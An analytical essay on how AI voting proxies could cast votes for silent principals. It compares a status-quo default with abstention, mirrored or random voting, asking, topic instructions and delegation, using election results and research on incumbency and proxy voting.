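Where the law already requires a special majority, default votes for the status quo raise the share of expressed votes a measure needs to pass. Florida's constitutional amendments need 60%, and one to protect abortion access fell short of that in 2024, according to The Florida Trib's *Supreme Court Justice Carlos Muñiz, 22 district court judges all remain on* (2026). If default votes were counted, such an amendment would need 0.6/(1 − *s*) of expressed votes, where *s* is the share of principals who are silent. That is 66.7% when 10% are silent and 100% when 40% are, at which point a single opponent could block the amendment.

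KSHB's *Missourians reject Amendment 3 in Nov. 3 election* (2026) reports that nearly 52% of Missouri voters approved an amendment in 2024 that removed the state's abortion ban, and that 55% voted against repealing the amendment in 2026. Under a status-quo default, proxies would have voted to keep the ban in 2024 and to keep abortion legal in 2026. Adding default votes equal to 4% of those cast would have been enough to keep the ban in 2024, and proxies would then have defaulted to keeping it in later votes.

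### Judges, representatives and open seats

Several American states ask voters whether to keep judges whom a governor appointed. "Yes" is the status-quo option in these retention votes, so a proxy that answered "No" to everything would vote to remove every judge.

Voters rarely remove judges, even without AI proxies. Florida voters have never removed one in a retention vote. A Missouri Supreme Court judge kept his seat in November 2026 with 62.8% of the vote, according to KBIA's *Mid-Missouri voters retain Supreme Court justice, appellate judges in Eastern and Western* (2026). Wendling reports in *48 Nebraska judges all leading up-or-down votes to stay in office* that all 48 Nebraska judges on the ballot that month were ahead in early results. One of them, Cindy Volkmer, had 75% of the vote, though only 38.5% of the lawyers who rated her recommended keeping her. Default votes would widen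 such margins and make it harder for people who follow the courts to remove a judge.

Arizona's voters removed three judges in 2026. One of them, Anni Hill Foster, lost by 525,834 votes to 521,612, according to *Arizona judge ousters spur push for judicial election reform* (2026). An additional 4,223 default votes for retention would have kept her in office. Local Republican groups opposed her, one of them over her rulings in election cases, and progressive groups opposed her over her earlier work as a Republican governor's lawyer. People who think judges need protection from such campaigns might welcome default votes for retention, but those votes would also protect a judge whom most lawyers did not recommend.

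If the reference ballot were an election in which 350 people backed the challenger and 250 the incumbent, the 400 default votes would re-elect the incumbent by 650 to 350. Where the candidate with the most votes wins, an incumbent could win without any expressed support. If two challengers split the 600 expressed votes evenly, each would get 300 and lose to the incumbent's 400 default votes.

The default would probably matter more in primaries than in general elections. A principal's vote in November can usually be predicted from her party, but in a primary all the candidates belong to that party, so the proxy would use the default more often. Seven Democratic House members lost their primaries in 2026, nearly all to younger challengers, and four Republicans lost theirs, according to WSOC-TV's *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats*. Nobody can say how many would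 have won with default votes, but a rule that protects sitting members would work against generational change within a party.

Open seats, where no incumbent is running, have no status-quo option, and 2026 had a record number of them. A designer could not justify defaulting to the outgoing member's party by citing how often incumbents win. Erikson and Titiunik (2015) explain that an incumbent's personal advantage is different from any advantage of the party that holds the seat, such as an organisation that keeps helping its later candidates.

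### How much voters like incumbents

Incumbents win so often that a default vote for them can look like a safe prediction. In every election from 1964 to 2022, at least 85% of House members who sought re-election won, according to Ballotpedia's *Annual Congressional Competitiveness Report, 2024*. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conjectured in 1988 that status-quo bias alone could turn an evenly divided electorate into a 59–41 win for the incumbent.

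Frequent wins are poor evidence of that bias, because most members represent places that lean towards their party. FairVote's *18 Months from Election Day 2026, 81% of House seats are already* reports that 97% of House incumbents in the 2024 general election won, but estimates that they did only 1.1 points better than expected. Jacobson, in *It's Nothing Personal*, links the long decline in incumbents' advantage to stronger party loyalty and straight-ticket voting. One estimate covering many kinds of American election attributes about five-eighths of incumbents' success to sharing their voters' party, another eighth to the personal characteristics that got them elected, and the remaining quarter to the effects of holding office.

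Even that quarter includes much besides a preference for the status quo. Office-holders raise money more easily, get their names in the news and can claim credit for local projects. They may also discourage strong opponents from running. Hall and Snyder (2013) calculated that the effect of discouraging strong opponents accounts for only 5% to 7% of a party's incumbency advantage where the previous election was nearly tied. *Challenger Quality and the Incumbency Advantage* tentatively puts it at 30% to 40% for state legislatures. The estimates could both be right, since they cover different offices and use different methods.

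Familiarity is closer to a preference for the status quo. Druckman, Kifer and Parkin (2017) report an experiment on campaign messages in which voters tended to rely on criteria that favour incumbents, such as familiarity, unless the incumbent's own campaign emphasised issues and image. A proxy has no reason to copy this habit. It can read about both candidates without any effort from its principal, and her vague memory of a name on a lawn sign is not evidence of what she wants.

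Experiments can isolate the effect of the incumbent label from everything else that comes with office. In November 2012, researchers showed 997 Americans profiles of two invented candidates for Congress. Some profiles identified one candidate as the current representative, some also stated that he had served for 2 or 22 years, and others left out incumbency. The label had no reliable effect on which candidate people preferred, and an earlier pilot with 979 people had a similar result. Giving a candidate the respondent's own party moved preferences by 1.3 to 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, so participants evidently paid attention to the profiles.

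Presidents may be an exception. In *Two terms of endearment?*, Kane asked 3,351 people how they would have voted in an imaginary presidential election "many decades ago", with an average economy and no major war. Describing one candidate as a president seeking a second term raised that candidate's support by about 5.6 percentage points. A new candidate whose party had held the presidency for eight years did no better than one about whom people were told nothing.

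Kane attributes the advantage to a belief among many Americans that presidents should normally get two terms, and 56.4% of the people he asked agreed. He argues that status-quo bias can't easily explain why the advantage disappears after the second term. However, his experiment can't rule out a preference for the person already in office, because the candidate whose party had held the presidency for two terms had not been president. Under either explanation, the finding gives a designer no grounds for making a proxy default to an incumbent county treasurer or a senator in her fifth term.

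An incumbency effect of 5.6 points does not support a default that gives the sitting president every silent principal's vote. If 400 silent principals would otherwise split evenly, the effect would give the president about 222 of their votes, whereas the default would give the president all 400.

### Left, right and the law as it stands

The default has no built-in ideology. In Missouri, it would have voted against abortion rights in 2024 and for them two years later. In the state's judicial retention votes, it would have helped judges appointed by governors of either party.

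If designers extended the status-quo default to candidates, the party with more seats at risk would gain. In 2026 that was the Republicans, when 37 members of their House caucus lost in the general election and no Democratic incumbent lost to a Republican. In earlier decades it might have been the Democrats, whom Jacobson describes as the main beneficiaries of the conditions that had given incumbents their large advantage.

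The rule has no fixed political direction, but it still harms some people more than others. It helps those who benefit from present law, and a movement that wants ten laws changed loses more than one that wants two changed. A default can also preserve a law's text while its effect shrinks. If a minimum wage is fixed at $15 and prices rise by 3% a year, after ten years it buys what $11.16 buys today. Restoring its value would require a change, which the default would vote against, so employers would gain from the lower real wage without having to persuade anyone to cut it.

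### Whose silence it would count

A proxy will have less data on people who rarely vote, answer questionnaires or talk about politics, and the way these people fill in ballots suggests where the gaps will be.

In *Understanding Nonpartisan Roll-Off Among Straight Party Voters*, Thornburg, Davis and Buell studied South Carolinians who marked a single box to vote for all of one party's candidates. That box doesn't fill in nonpartisan offices or ballot questions. In Charleston County, about a quarter of the people who used it left every nonpartisan office blank. People who used the box were also more likely to leave ballot questions blank than people who chose the same party's candidates one by one. If a voter left the school board race and a drainage charter question blank, a proxy that learned from that ballot would have good evidence of the voter's party preference but none of their views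 on those two contests.

Voters left the contest blank for different reasons. In a 2018 exit poll in Aiken County, straight-ticket voters with a college education were more likely to say they had deliberately skipped the school board contest, while those without one were more likely to be unsure whom they had voted for. Some of the college-educated voters may have been content to leave the decision to others, and some of the less educated voters had probably misunderstood the ballot. The blanks look identical on the ballot, so a proxy that treats each one as contentment would misread the less educated voters more often.

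Whether default votes would harm such people depends on how the present law affects them. Suppose the thousand principals consist of 500 with good records, 100 of whom are silent, and 500 with thin records, 300 of whom are silent. The table shows two ways they could produce the reference ballot, assuming that silent people share the views of others in their group.

| | Thin-record group wants the change | Thin-record group opposes it |
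|---|---|---|
| Expressed votes, good records (for–against) | 180–220 | 320–80 |
| Expressed votes, thin records (for–against) | 170–30 | 30–170 |
| Count if silent proxies abstain | 350–250 | 350–250 |
| Count under the status-quo default | 350–650 | 350–650 |
| What all 1,000 want | 650–350 | 475–525 |

If the change is a bus route to a poor estate, the middle column may apply. The default would vote against the route on behalf of 255 silent residents of the estate who want it, defeating a plan that nearly two-thirds of the town supports. If the change would close the estate's clinic, the last column is more likely. Abstention would then let better-recorded residents close the clinic against the wishes of a narrow majority, while the default would keep it open. The totals are the same in both cases, so a designer couldn't tell from them alone which rule would serve the estate.

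There is limited evidence that politically inactive people lean towards whoever is in office, which a designer might cite to defend the rule. Kane found that among 2,527 people who voted in all four presidential elections from 2008 to 2020, those with less education or less interest in politics were more likely to have backed both incumbents seeking re-election, Barack Obama in 2012 and Donald Trump in 2020. But only about 3% of the sample voted for both, and Kane calls the analysis exploratory. The analysis also excludes people who seldom vote, who are the most likely to have thin records.

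### When the rule restrains a government

A default against change can work against the people in power, because governments often need voters to approve their plans. The repeal that Missourians rejected in 2026 came from the Republican-led legislature, and the governor raised money and campaigned for it, according to KJZZ's *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* (2026). Default votes would have counted against the repeal. In Fisher and Renwick's data, prime ministers won only just over half of the referendums in which they supported the change, and they would have won fewer with default votes against it.

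This restraint works only where a government needs voters' approval. A council that can close a street by its own vote will do so, and the default will then favour keeping the closure in any public vote to reverse it. A party with a brief majority would have good reason to enact as much as it could before the next election. The default therefore restrains a government most on constitutional questions, which usually require a referendum, and may strengthen it on ordinary laws.

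Stability has some value. Suppose support for closing the high street drifts between 48% and 52%, and the town votes on it every year. Under simple majority rule, the council would keep putting up bollards and taking them down, and shopkeepers could not plan deliveries. If 10% of principals were silent, their default votes would keep the street as it was until 55.6% of the others wanted a change. But a town that wanted this stability could openly require 55% support for any change. Unlike the default, that rule would not protect a closure that four-fifths of the people with known views want to end.

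Spoerre (2026), in *Missourians rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they’re not giving up yet*, reports that Missouri voters also made it harder for lawmakers to overturn measures that citizens had approved. Voters chose that protection themselves, and it covers laws with a public mandate, whereas a status-quo default gives as much protection to laws that no voter approved.

### Ways to use the rule

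A status-quo default would give officials who dislike a proposal more to gain from wording it confusingly. Dubin and Kalsow, in *Participation in Direct Legislation*, used individual ballots from Los Angeles County and found that people were less likely to vote on a proposition when its text was harder to read. On bonds and citizens' initiatives, they were also less likely to vote "Yes". With the default, if a voter gave up on a question, the proxy could cast a vote against the proposal instead of leaving it blank.

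Crowding the ballot could have a similar effect. Suppose proxies are unsure about half of all questions, and each principal will answer at most ten messages. On a ballot of 20 questions, a proxy asks about ten and gets ten answers. If opponents of one measure sponsor 20 more, the proxy is unsure about 20 questions but still gets only ten answers. Principals are then silent on a quarter of all questions on average, and the effective threshold rises from 50% to 66.7%. The extra measures don't need to pass or be related to the one their sponsors want to defeat.

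Supporters of a change can counter the default by publicising the change, but that costs money. Across 17 contested school board races, Thornburg and colleagues found that fewer voters left the contest blank where campaigns spent more, and that the drop was largest among straight-ticket voters. The default would therefore hurt a change less if its backers were rich.

Legislators could also try to remove every default vote against an unpopular change by attaching the renewal of an expiring law to it. Missouri's legislators combined the abortion ban with a ban on gender-affirming care for minors, which the state auditor thought was far more popular. State law already prohibited that care, but its bans on puberty blockers and hormone therapy expire in 2027. Rejecting the proposal would have kept the present abortion law but let part of the ban on care lapse. A careful proxy would find that neither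 answer keeps both laws as they are, and would abstain.

A software company could sway a vote more simply, because one setting controls many proxies. Suppose it had 10,000 silent customers in Judge Foster's retention vote, equal to about 1% of the number of people who voted. If their proxies abstained, she would still lose by 4,222 votes, the actual margin. If they voted for the status quo, she would stay by 5,778, and if they voted "No" whenever a customer's preference was unclear, she would lose by 14,222. The company could describe any of these settings as cautious in its product description.

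The company may also have an interest in the result. When the proposal is to regulate AI voting proxies, the status-quo option is to leave them unregulated, and the proxies of everyone who hadn't thought about the matter would vote for that.

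## Other rules for silent voters, compared on the same ballot

On the reference ballot, supporters of the change lead by 100 expressed votes. The change fails only if the proxies of the 400 silent principals cast at least 100 more votes against it than for it. Under the status-quo default, all 400 proxies vote against it. The table compares this default with six other rules.

| Rule | Result | What the proxies need | Main failure | Easiest manipulation |
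|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo default | Fails, 350–650 | A label for the status-quo option | Counts silent supporters as opponents | Keep supporters silent, or change the label |
| Abstention | Passes, 350–250 | Nothing | Ignores silent principals who have a view | Keep the other side's voters silent |
| Mirrored voting | Passes, about 583–417 | The expressed totals | Assumes silent principals resemble the others | Choose whose votes to mirror |
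| Random voting, 37.5% in favour | Expected tie, 500–500 | An estimate of silent opinion | Leaves close votes to chance | Shift the estimate |
| Asking the principal | Passes unless "No" replies lead by 100 | The principal's time | Many people don't reply | Slant the question |
| Advance choice by topic | Passes unless "No" instructions lead by 100 | An instruction that fits the ballot | Instructions conflict or go out of date | Draft the measure to fit a popular topic |
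| Delegation to a named person | Passes unless delegated "No" votes lead by 100 | A delegate who votes | A few people collect many votes | Win over popular delegates |

### Mirrored voting

Mirrored voting splits the 400 silent votes in the same proportions as the expressed votes, which gives about 233 for the change and 167 against. If the calculation includes every voter's ballot, this cannot alter the winner under simple majority or any other rule that requires a fixed share of votes cast. But it makes the change look more popular, because the town sees 583 votes for a plan that only 350 people said they want.

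Mirrored voting can change the result where the law counts supporters as a share of the whole electorate. If a change needs 501 supporters out of 1,000 and 350 people state their support, it fails when silent proxies abstain but passes under mirrored voting.

The choice of whose votes to mirror can also decide the outcome. Suppose another thousand residents mark their own ballots, with 430 for the change and 570 against. If the silent proxies abstain, the change fails by 820 to 780. If they mirror only the company's other customers, it passes by about 1,013 to 987, because those customers' votes count for more than their neighbours' votes. Mirroring the whole town avoids this, but the software then needs the town-wide totals before it can finish voting.

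### Voting at random

If 30% of supporters and 50% of opponents have not stated their views, 37.5% of the silent principals favour the change. Each of their proxies could then vote for it with a probability of 37.5% and against it otherwise. On average, this adds 150 votes for and 250 against, for a result of 500 to 500. In any one election, the change would have about a 48% chance of passing, a 48% chance of failing and a 4% chance of a tie.

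Random voting serves individuals worse than the status-quo default does. If the estimate is right, the default votes correctly for 250 of the 400 silent principals, and random voting does so for about 212. But random voting gives a more accurate total because its mistakes roughly cancel. It records about as many supporters as opponents on the wrong side, while the default's 150 mistakes all count against the change.

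The accuracy of that total depends on the estimate. If the company estimates silent support at 35%, the change has about a 14% chance of passing, but at 40% it has about an 83% chance. Few polls could reliably distinguish those figures, so a company with an interest in the result could choose the one it preferred. It could remove chance by casting exactly 150 votes for and 250 against, but the estimate would still determine the outcome.

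A proxy can also vote without an estimate by copying a randomly chosen person who has expressed a view. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider (2021), in *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences*, analysed a similar arrangement, in which people who don't want to vote hand their votes to others whose preferences they don't know. In their model, each voter independently favours option A with the same probability, above one half. They proved that handing over any number of votes makes A less likely to win than if the non-voters abstained.

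A group with three voters and two non-voters shows why. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of favouring A. If the non-voters abstain, A wins 64.8% of the time. If they give their votes to different people, any two voters can still outvote the third, so nothing changes. If both votes go to the same person, she has three of the five votes and decides alone, and A wins only 60% of the time. This happens one time in three, so A's overall chance falls to 63.2%. (The paper puts the probability at one in nine, which is the chance that both votes go to one particular voter.)

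In a larger example with an average of 20 voters, A's chance falls from 81.4% to 79.1% when ten people hand over their votes. It recovers to 80.9% when 300 do, because that many random choices divide in nearly the same proportions as the voters. Limiting each voter to two votes reduces the harm slightly.

The theorem assumes that voters' preferences are independent. Gersbach and colleagues give a counterexample in which two people always oppose A, while A has four supporters 60% of the time and one supporter the rest of the time. One handed-over vote then raises A's chance of winning from 60% to about 67%, because it can prevent A's defeat when A has one supporter and cannot hurt A when it has four.

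On the reference ballot, copying a randomly chosen expressed vote for each silent voter would almost certainly pass the change, which needs 151 of the 400 silent votes and would get about 233. But if the expressed votes were split 305 to 295, the side with 295 would win about 19% of the time.

### Asking, with a limit on questions

A proxy that asks its principal gets evidence of the principal's view on the actual question. If 200 of the silent principals reply and split evenly, and the other 200 proxies abstain, the change passes by 450 to 350. Asking becomes difficult when there are many questions.

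Groups that vote often already face decision fatigue. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wants new DAO designs that address it and suggests using AI. To avoid adding to the fatigue, such software, when unsure, could ask its user only about questions important to them and abstain on the rest. But it may misjudge what is important. For example, it may abstain on a drainage vote because a resident has never mentioned drainage, when she may not know that her house stands on a flood plain.

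A company could also divide the questions among its customers. Suppose the same 400 principals are silent on 20 questions, and each will answer five. If the software picks each person's five at random, every question gets about 100 replies. On each question, the other 300 proxies could vote at random in proportion to those replies. An estimate from 100 of 400 people would usually be within about eight points of the truth, which is good enough for lopsided questions but not for one as close as the reference ballot. The estimate would also be wrong if people who ignored the message held different views from those who answered it.

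### How the question can create the bias

A proxy that asks voters what they want may create a preference for the status quo by how it describes the options. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) tested this with 756 people, most of them in Britain. A chatbot talked to each person about an unrelated subject, such as music or property, and then presented one of three decisions adapted from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's 1988 questionnaire: a road-safety budget, an investment or a choice between two college teaching jobs. The chatbot presented both options as new to some people and told others that one was the existing arrangement.

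The budget decision showed a clear bias. When the existing budget gave 60% to car safety and 40% to highway safety, 39% of people chose that split. In the neutral version, 29% chose it, and when the existing budget was an even split, only 10% did. The other decisions showed no reliable effect. For the investment, 76% chose the moderate-risk option when they already held it and 79% when they held the riskier one. The job decision leaned towards the status quo, by 61% to 51%, but each group had only about 40 people, so the difference could easily be chance. Pilli and Nallur suggest that a choice between the American coasts may have meant little to their mostly British participants.

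They also tested whether a tiring conversation strengthens the bias, by making some participants calculate the features of several properties and remember them before deciding. The gap in the budget task grew from about 30 points to 37, and the other two decisions also moved towards the status quo. This fits the idea that mental effort makes people stick with what exists, but the groups were too small to establish it.

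Suppose 200 silent principals on the reference ballot would split evenly on a neutral question. If presenting the rival option as the existing one lowered support by 19 points, as it did for the 60–40 budget in the budget task, they would reply 62 to 138, and the change would pass by only 412 to 388. A proxy should keep the conversation short and describe both options in the same terms. But it must still say which one exists, because voters need to know that to judge the cost of changing. The company could give different wordings to randomly chosen groups and publish how much the replies differed.

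### Instructions by topic

A principal could choose defaults in advance to avoid later questions. She might tell her proxy to vote against new borrowing, support flood defences and abstain on judges. Suppose 60 of the silent principals have an instruction favouring the change, 140 have one opposing it, and 200 have none and abstain. The change then passes by 410 to 390.

These votes follow instructions the principals chose, and because people choose differently, the software doesn't put everyone on the same side. But each principal chose before she knew what the proposals would be. A proposal for a flood wall paid for by a bond triggers two of the instructions above, which conflict. The proxy could ask her to rank them during setup or consult her when they conflict. A sponsor who knew that many residents had told their proxies to support flood defences could also add an unpopular car park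 to a flood wall proposal. The proxy could show the principal which instruction applies before it votes, so that she has a chance to object, though she may not read that message either.

### Delegation to a named person

A principal may find it easier to name someone she trusts. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which each voter names a default delegate, who receives the vote only if the voter doesn't cast it. If the delegate doesn't vote either, the vote passes to the delegate's own delegate, and so on. If nobody in the chain votes, the vote doesn't count.

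In one of their examples, A names B as her delegate, B names C, and C names A. A votes in 80% of elections, B in 30% and C in 20%. B's vote therefore comes from B 30% of the time, from C 14% of the time and from A about 45% of the time. It goes unused about 11% of the time, when all three stay away. Without a delegate, it would go unused 70% of the time.

Earlier researchers often treated such circles as a fault, because they assumed that anyone who names a delegate never votes. Brill and colleagues show that sensible voters may create them. In their model, people have positions on a line from 0 to 1, prefer delegates close to them, and would rather lose their vote than give it to someone too far away. An arrangement is stable if nobody can do better by naming someone else. Under mild assumptions, every connected group of delegations in a stable arrangement contains exactly one circle. A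 stable arrangement doesn't always exist, even with three voters, but they found one in all 20,000 simulated cases.

AI proxies complicate this system because a delegate's proxy may find no view to act on. Suppose ten residents name a hydraulic engineer as their delegate, and her own proxy finds nothing in her record about the flood wall. If it follows the status-quo default and the system treats that as her vote, all eleven votes count against the wall. When a delegate's proxy casts a default vote, the system should therefore pass the delegations to the next person in the chain instead of counting them with that vote.

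Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, use a different kind of default. Each voter gives her own answer to the question and also names a trustee, whose answer replaces hers. If the trustees form a circle, the majority answer among them counts for all of them and for everyone who delegated to them. For example, if three voters in a circle answer "Yes", "Yes" and "No", all three votes become "Yes".

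They designed this to prevent a vote in which everyone delegates and nobody decides. Suppose each of *n* voters chooses at random among "Yes", "No" and the other *n* − 1 voters. The probability that all of them delegate is

((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))^*n*,

which approaches 1/*e*², or about 13.5%, as *n* grows. With the extra answers, the probability that every voter ends up abstaining approaches zero. Christoff and Grossi don't offer the 13.5% as a realistic forecast, since real people don't choose at random. Their remedy also needs an answer from every voter, which is what a silent principal hasn't given. When there is no answer to be found anywhere, they argue that the group should remain undecided, to avoid a bias towards accepting or rejecting the proposal. A status-quo default has exactly that bias.

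A principal might choose a delegate who agrees with her on the subjects she knows. Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2024), in *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting*, examine how well this can work when a group picks one winner from many proposals and each voter has studied only a few. They assume ideal representatives, who know everyone's true preferences and want only to elect the proposal with the most true support. If voters accept a representative who agrees with them on at least half of what they have studied, two representatives are enough to elect the best proposal. A single representative can guarantee a winner with at least a third of the best proposal's support.

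If voters insist on a representative who agrees with them on more than half of the proposals they have studied, a single representative can fail almost completely. Suppose 1,000 voters would all support a proposal that none of them has studied. They form 500 pairs, and each pair has studied only two other proposals. Both members support the first but disagree about the second. A representative can agree fully with only one member of each pair, so the other votes directly for the pair's first proposal. That proposal then beats the one all 1,000 would support by a single vote, although only two people support it.

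The example is a worst case, and most referendums offer only two options. But it shows that requiring closer agreement isn't always safer, because it can leave a voter without a delegate who would have served her well.

Delegation also concentrates power. On the reference ballot, one opponent who received votes from 100 silent principals could defeat the change by tying the vote. A cap on the votes one person can hold would prevent this, but principals whose votes exceeded her cap would need a second choice or lose their votes.

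### Repairs to the status-quo default

A town or company that wants to keep the status-quo default could limit the damage most simply by counting default votes separately. Officials would then report 350 votes for the change, 250 against and 400 by default, and readers could see that the change had a majority among people with known views. The change would still fail, and its supporters would have good reason to dispute the result.

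Separate counting also reduces privacy. Each default vote must carry a mark, and in a small district the marks could reveal who had given their proxy no view. According to The Block, Buterin suggested protecting privacy in DAOs with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. These might let a company prove how many of its votes were defaults without identifying anyone, but few voters could check the proof themselves.

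A cap on default votes would change the result as well as how it is reported. If default votes could make up at most 10% of all votes counted, the reference ballot would include 66 of them, and the change would pass by 350 to 316. Under that cap, the effective threshold could never exceed 55.6%. Any cap below one-seventh would let this change pass.

To apply the cap, somebody would have to choose which 66 of the 400 default votes to count, or give each about a sixth of its normal weight. If several companies supplied proxies, they would also need a joint count. The cap also removes the best formal argument for the default, that no change can pass without support from most principals. With 66 default votes, a change could pass even if 666 of the 1,000 principals opposed it.

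Publishing the effective threshold before the vote would tell both campaigns what share of expressed votes the change needed, which is more than 83.3% on the reference ballot. The figure could only be a forecast, because the threshold would fall to 71.4% if 100 silent principals then told their proxies what they thought. The notice might encourage supporters of the change to reach silent principals, but it would also show opponents how much they could gain by keeping those principals uninterested.

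The last rule applies the default only to changes that voters can't undo. Silent voters' proxies would abstain on a one-year trial closure of the high street, which would pass by 350 to 250, but would vote against demolishing the town's old theatre. This fits the argument from caution better than a default for every question. But someone has to decide which changes are irreversible, and sponsors could avoid the default by splitting a permanent scheme into steps that each look temporary.

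The default should also apply only where a "No" leaves the choice open. If the theatre will collapse without repairs, a vote against paying for them may destroy it just as a vote for demolition would. Even with that limit on the default, the protection it gives would vary with the number of silent principals, unlike the protection from a two-thirds requirement written into law.
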